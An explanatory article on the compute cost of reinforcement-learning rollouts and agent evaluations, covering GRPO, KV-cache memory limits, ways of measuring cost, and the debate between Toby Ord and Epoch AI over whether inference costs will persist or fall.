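# The cost of rollouts and agent evaluation in AI experiments

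## How reinforcement learning and agent evaluation use compute

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the attempt receives a score that determines how the model's weights change. They also test models as agents, which work through a task over many steps with tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. Both activities require rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, including the model's reasoning, tool calls and answer. Producing a rollout is inference, the same kind of computation a chatbot uses to answer a question. In reinforcement learning, this often takes more time than updating the weights.

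Pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, uses text that already exists. A forward pass computes the model's predictions for every next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document at once, and a backward pass computes how each weight should change to improve them. The text doesn't depend on what the model does, so developers can prepare it in advance and reuse it. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained generates much of the text it learns from, in the form of rollouts. The model is called the policy when viewed as a rule that gives probabilities for the next token. Each update changes the policy, so the system has to keep generating new rollouts, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

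### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of B tasks, such as mathematics problems. An inference engine, which is software for running models quickly, generates G rollouts for each task. It samples tokens at random from the policy's probabilities, so the rollouts differ. A grader then scores all B × G rollouts. The grader may be a fixed checker that compares answers, a run of software tests, a learned reward model or another language model acting as judge. The training software converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than a baseline. A gradient update then changes the weights to make the tokens of good rollouts more probable and those of bad rollouts less probable. The system copies the new weights to the inference engine before starting the next batch.

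*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company trained a model called R1-Zero. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts, so the full 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200, and up to 65,536 after that. DeepSeek departed from the simple loop by generating 8,192 rollouts at a time and splitting them into 16 batches for 16 successive updates, so most updates used rollouts from a slightly older policy.

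R1-Zero's advantages came from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The standard method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares each rollout with the others on the same task. If r₁ to r_G are the scores in one group, the advantage of rollout i is

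A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If the policy produces four rollouts for a problem and only one is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. When the grader scores only the final result, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, including tokens in any false starts in the correct one.

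If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group's scores then contribute nothing to the update, even though generating the four attempts used compute.

For each token, GRPO divides the token's probability under the policy being updated by its probability under the policy that generated it. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and updates the policy to increase the result. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, the objective gives no further benefit once the ratio rises above 1 + ε for a rollout with positive advantage or falls below 1 − ε for one with negative advantage, where ε is a constant that the developer sets. A separate penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

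GRPO needs every score in a group before it can compute any of the group's advantages. Xu (2026), in a practitioner's guide to these systems, lists this wait among three constraints that usually affect elapsed time more than the backward pass does. The other two are using fresh weights and keeping stored intermediate results close to the chip that will use them.

In synchronous training the update waits for every rollout in the batch, and generation waits for the new weights. The time for a step is then a plain sum:

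T_step = T_rollout + T_grading + T_update + T_weight copy

In synchronous training, a straggler, a rollout much longer than the rest of its batch, delays the update until it finishes. Asynchronous training generates rollouts and updates the policy at the same time. This removes much of the waiting but introduces staleness, the number of updates between the policy that generated a rollout and the policy being trained on it.

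Generating rollouts and updating the model also suit different hardware. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes generation as easy to split across independent groups of GPUs, the chips that do most of this computing. The update needs tightly connected GPUs because they exchange data constantly. Some systems alternate both jobs on the same GPUs. Others give each job its own GPUs, but under synchronous training one set sits idle while the other works. In the paper's own measurements on shared GPUs, generation took up to 73% of the time for each training step.

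### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the engine processes the whole prompt in parallel, much as a forward pass in training does. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. The engine stores them in memory as the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

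Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as often limited by arithmetic speed and decode as limited by memory. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates how severe the memory limit is during decode. When a model with P parameters generates a single rollout, each token takes about 2P arithmetic operations (a multiplication and an addition for each weight), and the chip must fetch every weight from memory. At two bytes per weight, that is about one operation per byte fetched. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so its arithmetic units are idle almost all the time.

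For example, Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 140 GB of weights, which require at least two H100s. Each chip reads 3.35 TB per second, so the pair needs about 21 milliseconds to read the weights once, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. A rollout on that hardware can therefore generate at most about 48 tokens per second, and one of 32,768 tokens takes at least 11 minutes.

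The gradient update takes more arithmetic per token than the rollout because it adds a backward pass. But the rollout is complete by then, so the chips can process all its tokens in parallel.

Engines recover much of the lost capacity by batching, which means decoding many rollouts together so that each fetch of the weights serves them all. With about 295 rollouts in the batch, fetching the weights would no longer limit decoding speed on an H100. Reinforcement learning suits batching because the trainer has a full batch of tasks ready at the start of each step.

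Batching helps long rollouts less, because each one has its own KV cache. For Llama-3-70B, the cache takes 2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 dimensions × 2 bytes, or 327,680 bytes per token, so a single sequence of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, which leaves room for 11 such sequences after loading the weights, far fewer than 295. A bigger batch also doesn't improve the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic for the cache, since each added rollout has its own cache to read. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point.

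Model design can shrink the cache. By Singh's figures, DeepSeek-V2 stores about 69,000 bytes per token, roughly a fifth of what Llama-3-70B stores, though its cache still grows in proportion to length. Hardware trends, however, have made memory bandwidth more of a bottleneck. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

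### Agent rollouts and evaluations

An agent's rollout alternates between model output and tool results. *Heddle* (2026), which describes a system for scheduling such rollouts, uses coding agents as an example. Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The model generates reasoning and a command to open a file. The scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs the loop, executes the command and adds the file's contents to the context. The engine prefills the new text, the model decodes its next action, perhaps an edit or a test run, and the cycle repeats. In the training system that *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes, the loop ends when the model gives a final response with no tool call, when it uses up a budget of calls or tokens, or when an error occurs. The grader scores the rollout only after the loop ends.

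Gholipour and colleagues write such a rollout as (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_H, o_H), where x is the task, each a is something the model generates, each o is what comes back, and H is the number of turns. Running the rollout involves decoding all the a's, prefilling repeatedly as the context grows, and waiting for the tools. While a tool such as a test suite runs, the engine can either keep the KV cache in memory, where it takes up space other rollouts could use, or discard it and prefill the whole context again afterward.

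An evaluation consists of the same generation and scoring, with no gradient update at the end and no new weights to copy. It can still require many rollouts, because a sampled answer varies from one attempt to the next. *DeepSeek-R1* reports accuracy as the average over k attempts per question:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) / k

Here p is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek typically set k between 4 and 64, and used 64 for the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The two AIME papers that year had 30 problems in total, so one score took 1,920 rollouts, almost as many as R1-Zero used in four training steps. DeepSeek also tracked AIME accuracy during training, and each check required generating a new set of answers.

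### Four measures of cost

Researchers report the resources an experiment uses in several units that do not convert neatly into one another. FLOP, or floating-point operations, measure how much arithmetic the experiment performs. Accelerator-hours (GPU-hours when the chips are GPUs) are the number of chips multiplied by the hours the experiment occupies them, whether they are busy or idle. Wall-clock time is how long the researcher waits. The cost in dollars depends on the price of an accelerator-hour and on any outside services the experiment uses.

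In pretraining, a FLOP count predicts accelerator-hours fairly reliably. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1-Zero, took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and so predicts 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours and $5.6 million. The hours are close, but the costs differ by almost a factor of two, mostly because the estimate assumes a lower price per GPU-hour. For rollouts, even the conversion from FLOP to hours is unreliable, because the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity that decoding uses depends on batch size, context length and time spent waiting. A FLOP count can therefore greatly understate the accelerator-hours that a rollout-heavy run needs.

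Wall-clock time and accelerator-hours can diverge just as widely. R1-Zero's training used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000 by assuming $2 per GPU-hour. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports runs on models of about 8 billion parameters that used four H200 GPUs for roughly 72 hours, or 288 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's run used some 350 times as many GPU-hours but took less than three times as long. The dollar figure also depends on the assumed rental price. At the April 2026 price of $2.49 per H100-hour used in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), R1-Zero's GPU-hours would cost about $251,000.

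The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement looks. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) presents a cheaper way to train agents that research a question. Compared with an earlier system, DR Tulu, it cost about 17 times less ($1,700 against more than $30,000) and used about 13 times fewer GPU-hours, but only 6.8 times fewer rollouts. The paper includes rollouts because GPU-hours also depend on the type of chip and how quickly the search tool responds. Gholipour and colleagues settle on the accelerator-hours needed to reach a chosen level of quality. That seems the most useful single measure for comparing training methods, since a method that reduces the compute per step may need more steps or never reach the target.

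### Why the cost of an experiment matters

Much of AI research consists of running experiments, and AI systems do a growing share of the work around them. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) list designing experiments, coding them, monitoring them and allocating compute among the tasks that AI might take over, and report that experts disagree on whether progress would then accelerate or level off. Limited compute is one reason to doubt that it would accelerate. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, doing everything else instantly would only double its pace, unless researchers also learned more from each experiment or ran experiments with less compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without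 more hardware, but concludes that there is a good chance the limit would not slow progress until a late stage. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how readily research labor can substitute for research compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but its empirical support shaky, and sees plausible ways for automated researchers to get around the bottleneck.

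## The view that inference will remain a lasting burden

If inference stays expensive, rollouts and evaluations will keep using up compute that AI research needs. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, is the main proponent of the view that inference will stay expensive, though he writes mostly about the cost of using AI rather than studying it. He argues that reinforcement learning improves language models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of every task. Developers could avoid this cost if more training produced the same gains, but Ord estimates that this would take far too much training.

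### Gains from longer outputs

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by improving its performance with the same number of tokens or by teaching it to use many more tokens productively. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separates these effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet model that he assumes it was built from. He plotted scores against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic axis. The reasoning model's results at different lengths lay close to a straight line, and the earlier model's score was slightly below it. Ord counts that gap as the gain from training when output length is held fixed, and the rise along the line as the gain from longer outputs.

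| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer outputs | Share from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest outputs had about 30 times as many tokens as the earlier model's. Using the same pair of models, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had previously attributed about half of the gains to training and half to inference. They credited training with all of the reasoning model's gains when its thinking was off, although even then it wrote about twice as much as the earlier model.

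Ord's split is better evidence about who pays for the gain than about what caused it, because without reinforcement learning the earlier model probably couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. The data also cover only two models, from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may depend less on long outputs. Greenblatt writes in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to solve hard competition problems with no written reasoning, though he worries that the model may have seen the problems in training.

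### Training costs and per-use costs

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a formula for the compute a model uses over its lifetime:

C ≈ ND + C_post-training + dNI

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens, d the number of times people use the model, and I the number of tokens it generates per use. The formula leaves out constant factors. Dividing by d gives the compute per use:

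C/d ≈ (ND + C_post-training)/d + NI

As d grows, each use carries a smaller share of the training cost, but NI stays the same. Suppose a developer spends an extra $100 million on training, and the model then answers 10 billion requests. The extra training adds one cent to the cost of each request, or half a cent if the model answers 20 billion. If the developer instead makes outputs 30 times as long, a request that used to cost one cent costs 30 cents, no matter how many requests there are.

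Ord roughly estimates that a GPT-4-level model has a trillion parameters, is trained on 10 trillion tokens and uses 1,000 tokens per answer. With those figures, answering requests will have used more compute than pretraining after 10 billion answers. At 30,000 tokens per answer, it would take only about 330 million answers.

In the discussion of *How well does RL scale?*, Ord adds that a company can't recover these costs by keeping a model in service longer, finding more users or getting each user to ask more, because the costs grow in proportion to all three, so it has to charge more per request. Many consumers pay around $1 a day, and Ord doubts that most would pay much more than $10. After one tenfold increase, he expects inference per request to grow only as fast as the cost per token falls. Cheaper tokens would then lead to longer outputs rather than lower bills, so the burden could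 last.

A commenter replied that longer outputs let models take on longer and more valuable tasks, for which customers will pay more. Ryan Greenblatt makes a related point in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. If a model uses eight times as much compute on a task that would take a person eight times as long, it is no more expensive relative to human labor. Inference becomes unaffordable only if its cost rises as a fraction of the human cost. Ord has examined that ratio separately by estimating what agents cost per hour of human work.

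### The 10,000-fold estimate

A company with many users would rather pay for an improvement once, through training. To estimate how much training this would take, Ord starts with two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, the company's first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis. One shows the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows the compute o1 uses to answer.

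Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reads each chart as covering a 100-fold range of compute, with the points close to a straight line. On such a line, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, b:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

With 100 times more inference, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. That is 60 points over two tenfold increases, so b is 30 points per tenfold increase. With 100 times more training, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66%, so b is about 16.5. Ord treats the training slope as half the inference slope, or 15. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 60/15 = 4 tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more training compute.

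The required increase is 10^(60/b), so it is very sensitive to the slope, b. Without Ord's rounding, a slope of 16.5 gives about 4,300 instead of 10,000. More generally, his rule is that matching any increase in inference takes the square of that increase in training, so a threefold increase in inference matches about a tenfold increase in training.

Ord checks the rule against a later OpenAI chart. As training compute grew 10,000-fold from early o1 to the final o3, accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* explains that the chart's axis probably counts only reinforcement learning, since the earliest version of o1 could hardly have scored 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute. Ord also finds that o3, with about 10 times o1's reinforcement learning, matched o1's scores using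 about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on two benchmarks, but Ord had to assume that OpenAI had increased training tenfold again.

These increases added little to the total cost of training while reinforcement learning was a small part of it. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, for example, increases the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, as they appeared to be for Grok 4 in a July 2025 chart from xAI, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more affordable tenfold increase. His November revision, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for an increase of 10 or 100 times. After that, he expects developers to rely mainly on longer outputs to turn more compute into better performance.

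### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain responded in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely through longer outputs, which users have to pay for each time. But he doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because the axes on the o1 charts have no numbers, the slopes are based on only a few points, and better algorithms can change them.

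Ord's November revision includes a version of the charts with relative compute marked on the axes, which confirms the 100-fold range. The absolute amounts of compute are still unknown, but calculating the slope doesn't require them.

The shortage of data is a bigger problem, because the training curves come from one company and one competition. The straight line for inference has broader support, since METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that many studies report roughly the same pattern. For reinforcement learning, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extrapolation in mathematics was highly reliable up to about twice the compute. Ord extrapolates much further, estimating that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. His estimate also depends on a second uncertain conversion, between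 inference and pretraining.

Denain's point about algorithms weakens the figure most. He cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), in which a training method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. In Ord's formula, doubling b from 15 to 30 cuts the required increase from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. The paper's experiments show that the figure depends heavily on the training method, but they used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show that it should be 100 for OpenAI's models. Denain adds that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget.

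Ord and a commenter on his essay found a possible reason for the shallow slope. The average length of R1-Zero's rollouts grew roughly linearly, from 500 to about 9,000 tokens over some 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total tokens grow with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If accuracy depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone would halve the slope. Ord warns that the explanation rests on some large assumptions. But if it is right, training scales poorly partly because rollouts get longer, and limiting their length would help.

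The comparison also applies only to tasks that a model could do with more inference alone. Denain points out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference.

The argument about per-use costs still holds, since it doesn't depend on the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI also seems to have gained less from each tenfold increase in training than from each tenfold increase in inference on AIME in 2024 and 2025. But the 10,000-fold figure describes OpenAI's models on that test and isn't a good guide to what current training methods can achieve. How long the burden lasts also depends on prices, and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year.

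### From users to researchers

Ord's argument is about companies and their customers. His formula counts the rollouts generated during training as part of C_post-training, a one-time cost spread across later uses. This makes sense for a company that releases a model to millions of people. Applying the argument to researchers requires further steps that Ord doesn't take.

Every training rollout runs the model, so an experiment repeats the compute for one use many times, about 5.3 million for R1-Zero. A method that needs rollouts three times as long has to generate three times as many tokens at every training step.

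Testing a model during training adds to the total. In their standard setup, Khatri and colleagues trained on 48 problems per step with 16 rollouts each, or 76,800 rollouts every 100 steps. After every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 other problems, again with 16 rollouts each. Each round of tests added 16,000 rollouts, about one for every five used in training.

Also, many experimental models never serve a customer, so the full cost of training them falls on the experiment, with no later use to spread it over. The study by Khatri and colleagues took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, four times as many as its largest single run. Epoch AI comes close to this point when it suggests that developing reasoning models might cost far more than the main training run if developers have to try many problems and reward models. But it had no data on research costs and was writing about the number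 of experiments, not the price of inference.

Measuring what a model can do with a large inference budget is especially expensive. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% with the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. The last score required 1,000 times as many rollouts as the first. A researcher who wants to plot scores against inference budget has to pay for the rollouts at each budget. With five budgets spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis over a 100-fold range, the largest accounts for more than two-thirds of the total cost.

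However, researchers can economize in ways that customers often can't. Khatri and colleagues limited reasoning to 12,288 tokens in most of their runs to save time, and found that their method of predicting results also worked at 32,768. Other people can also reuse a finding even if nobody uses the model that produced it. If an experiment leads to a better training method, every later run that uses it shares the benefit, much as customers share the cost of training.

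More training can also reduce the number of attempts needed on a test. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI reports that a version of o1 scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics after generating 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem. With the same problems and submission limit, o3 scored 396 after generating 1,024 solutions per problem, though each of its solutions may have been longer.

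The view that inference will remain a burden is therefore most convincing for researchers whose experiments need long rollouts or the most capable models. Someone studying how agents behave late in a long task can't cut the task short. Greenblatt's comparison with human labor doesn't help much here, because the available compute limits the experiment, not what a person would charge for the same task. Falling prices also help less, because they apply to a fixed level of performance, while frontier research keeps moving to more capable models.

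## The view that falling costs will offset the burden

Ord's critics accept that long outputs are expensive when a new model first produces them, but expect the cost to fall so quickly that it soon stops being a burden. Denain argues this in his reply for Epoch AI, using the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given level of performance. He objects that Ord's work on the cost of agents covers only models that were the best available at release, so it can't show how cheap a capability becomes afterward.

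### Why a given capability gets cheaper

The cost of a task is roughly a product:

cost ≈ tokens × chip time per token × price of chip time

Denain expects progress on every part of the cost. Smaller models catch up with larger ones, partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate good reasoning written by a frontier model. Smaller models and better inference engines both reduce the chip time needed for each token.

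Models also learn to reason in fewer tokens. Anthropic made the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4 much less wordy than that of Sonnet 3.7, the model in Ord's comparison. Denain adds that models are getting better at solving problems in a single forward pass, without written reasoning, though this may require larger models, which would offset some of the saving.

Newer chips cost more, but their performance has risen faster than their price. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the company's 2016 P100 for about 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose about 37-fold.

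Denain illustrates the combined effect with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini on high reasoning effort used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on low effort reached the same accuracy with about 5 million. It used 8.6 times fewer tokens, but each one cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year (3^(12/8)).

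The newer model's price per token was higher, so the saving in this example came entirely from its shorter reasoning. For a researcher waiting on rollouts, the drop in tokens may matter more than the lower bill, because if the two models decode at similar speeds, the wait shrinks by much more than the bill does.

Denain's overall estimate, which he calls very rough, is that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Suppose the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 for the job. The price would fall to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two at the faster rate, or to $10,000 and then $2,000 at the slower rate. He warns that the decline may slow, because models below some size probably can't be good general agents, however well developers distill them.

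### Measurements of the price decline

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the trend with what they believe is the largest dataset of benchmark costs. They took current token prices from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks models' prices and performance, and older prices from Internet Archive copies of the firm's pages. For each model, they used the lowest price available at each date between April 2024 and November 2025. They took the number of tokens each model had used on GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from Epoch AI's records. They then multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of one run of each benchmark. This method correctly counts a reasoning model as expensive if its tokens are cheap but its outputs are very long.

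They then fitted this equation:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score s is log(s / (1 − s)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in cost over time for a fixed score. The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer looking for value wouldn't choose it. Among the remaining models, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on AIME and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. The authors summarize this as 5 to 10 times a year.

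The SWE-bench estimate has the weakest support of the three, although that benchmark is the closest to agent work. It rests on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall in price to a small rise.

To find out why prices fell, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Their prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME, and the researchers attribute the faster fall among closed models to shrinking profit margins. Removing an assumed 30% annual fall in hardware costs leaves a fall of about 3.2-fold (4.6 × 0.7) on GPQA Diamond and 3.3-fold on AIME. They credit this remainder to algorithms, a broad category that includes distillation, better training data and new model designs as well as faster engines.

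Epoch AI's September 2026 report, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, estimates a faster decline, of 13-fold a year. Roodman based this figure on the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price falls about 47% a quarter on average, with slower declines on games (7- to 10-fold a year) and faster ones on mathematics (16- to 19-fold). In one extreme case, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with an o3 model in early 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

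The decline is steepest, at 66% a quarter (75-fold a year), just after a model first reaches a given level of performance. Two years later it has slowed to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up.

A third measurement found a much slower decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index like those statisticians use for computers, which adjusts the posted price per token for the capability of the models on sale. The index fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%, but it didn't fall between January and July 2026.

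| Source | What the estimate follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a given score, among the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token across all models, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token of the same model over time | 1.07-fold |

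The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. Zhu's index averages over the whole market, including models that few careful buyers would choose, and doesn't account for savings from models that finish a task in fewer tokens. Zhu also tested whether the capability-adjusted price per completed task had fallen, but couldn't establish that it had. That analysis used token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so Zhu says it can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

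The estimates of 5- to 13-fold apply to a researcher who is free to use the cheapest adequate model. For a researcher who needs one particular model, perhaps to reproduce an earlier result, the last row is closer, because the listed price of an existing model barely changes. Nearly all the savings come from switching to a new model.

### Growth in inference capacity

Prices depend on margins and subsidies as well as costs, so the physical capacity to run models is a useful check. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs models. The index, introduced earlier in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026), accounts for memory and for communication between chips. By this measure, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity, a standard measure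 of raw arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold.

Agent capacity per unit of arithmetic rose by almost 80% (4.6 / 2.6 ≈ 1.8). This helps rollouts, because decoding usually depends more on memory than on arithmetic. It also suggests that chips' arithmetic speed is no longer growing much faster than their memory bandwidth, as it did from 2012 to 2022.

However, greater capacity doesn't guarantee lower prices. Part of the growth came from companies buying more chips. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Inside an AI company, experiments compete with paying customers for the same chips.

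### Which savings reach a frontier experiment

Frontier experiments keep using more capable models and harder tasks, so their cost can rise even as the price of a given capability falls. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times more inference, the total cost rises tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues found both trends in the same data, with the cost of a given score falling while the cost of running the record-setting model rose between 3- and 18-fold a year.

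The range is imprecise because few models set records, so the authors' regressions on frontier models have only five to seven data points per benchmark. But the range already includes the effect of falling token prices, so on these benchmarks lower prices did not offset the rise in costs at the frontier. The authors think reinforcement learning costs probably follow the same pattern, since training also requires many rollouts on increasingly complex tasks. If so, researchers would get feedback on their changes more slowly.

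Some of the savings do reach frontier experiments. Better chips and most improvements to inference engines speed up any model, including the newest. Shorter reasoning also helps when the newest model needs fewer tokens, as with GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath. These savings make a frontier experiment cheaper than it would otherwise be, even if its cost still rises from year to year.

Using smaller models may save a lot, but not in experiments that require the newest model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 could support 30 to 60 million agents running Claude Fable 5 at once, or 1.9 billion running DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least 30 times as many. Researchers studying how Fable 5 behaves can't switch to the smaller model, but those testing a new training method might be able to, if their results on a small model also hold for a large one.

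Lower profit margins reduce costs for outside researchers who pay list prices, but not for a developer running experiments on its own chips, because the experiments still use the same amount of compute. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article similarly asked how much of the price decline comes from AI companies selling at a loss. If much of it does, the compute needed for a given result has fallen by less than the price.

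Researchers can also work slightly behind the frontier. Suppose the cost of working at the frontier grows by a factor g each year, while the cost of any fixed level falls by a factor d. Matching last year's frontier then costs 1/(g × d) as much as working at today's, or one-fifteenth if g = 3 and d = 5. But a team that stays a year behind still moves to a higher level every year, so its costs also triple each year and would fall only if it stayed at the same level.

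Waiting for costs to fall is a poor option for people who test new models for dangerous abilities, because by the time a test is cheap, many people can afford to use the capability it measures. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, presents the two trends as a problem for anyone preparing for capabilities that are about to arrive.

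### Whether benchmarks flatter cheap models

Estimates of the price of a fixed capability depend on how well the chosen test measures that capability. Denain concedes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If a small model matches a large one on GPQA Diamond but fails on unfamiliar tasks, the price of that score has fallen further than the price of the ability. He also gives little weight to an earlier Epoch AI analysis that found prices falling 9- to 900-fold a year. It didn't account for reasoning models, and he considers it unusually vulnerable to contamination, where test questions leak into training data.

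Of nine major benchmarks that Zhu could check, six behaved differently for newer and older models in a way that contamination would explain. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but under two of three statistical treatments it lowered the estimated yearly fall in the logarithm of the price by 0.40 to 0.51. That is a large change, since all Zhu's estimates of the fall lie between 0.34 and 0.89. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly while exaggerating the differences between them, and a price index depends on the size of those differences.

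The same correction might not apply to the estimates of 5- to 13-fold, which use different methods. Even if a correction halved the 13-fold rate on a log scale, the price would still fall about 3.6-fold (√13) each year. Researchers take a greater risk when they replace a large model with a cheap one. This is safest when the experiment resembles the benchmark, and least safe for long agent tasks, where one odd mistake can ruin a rollout.

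### Larger tasks and larger bills

An intermediate view is that bills are rising because tasks are getting larger. It is based on Greenblatt's comparison with human labor, which Denain considers relevant even to the high initial cost of a new capability.

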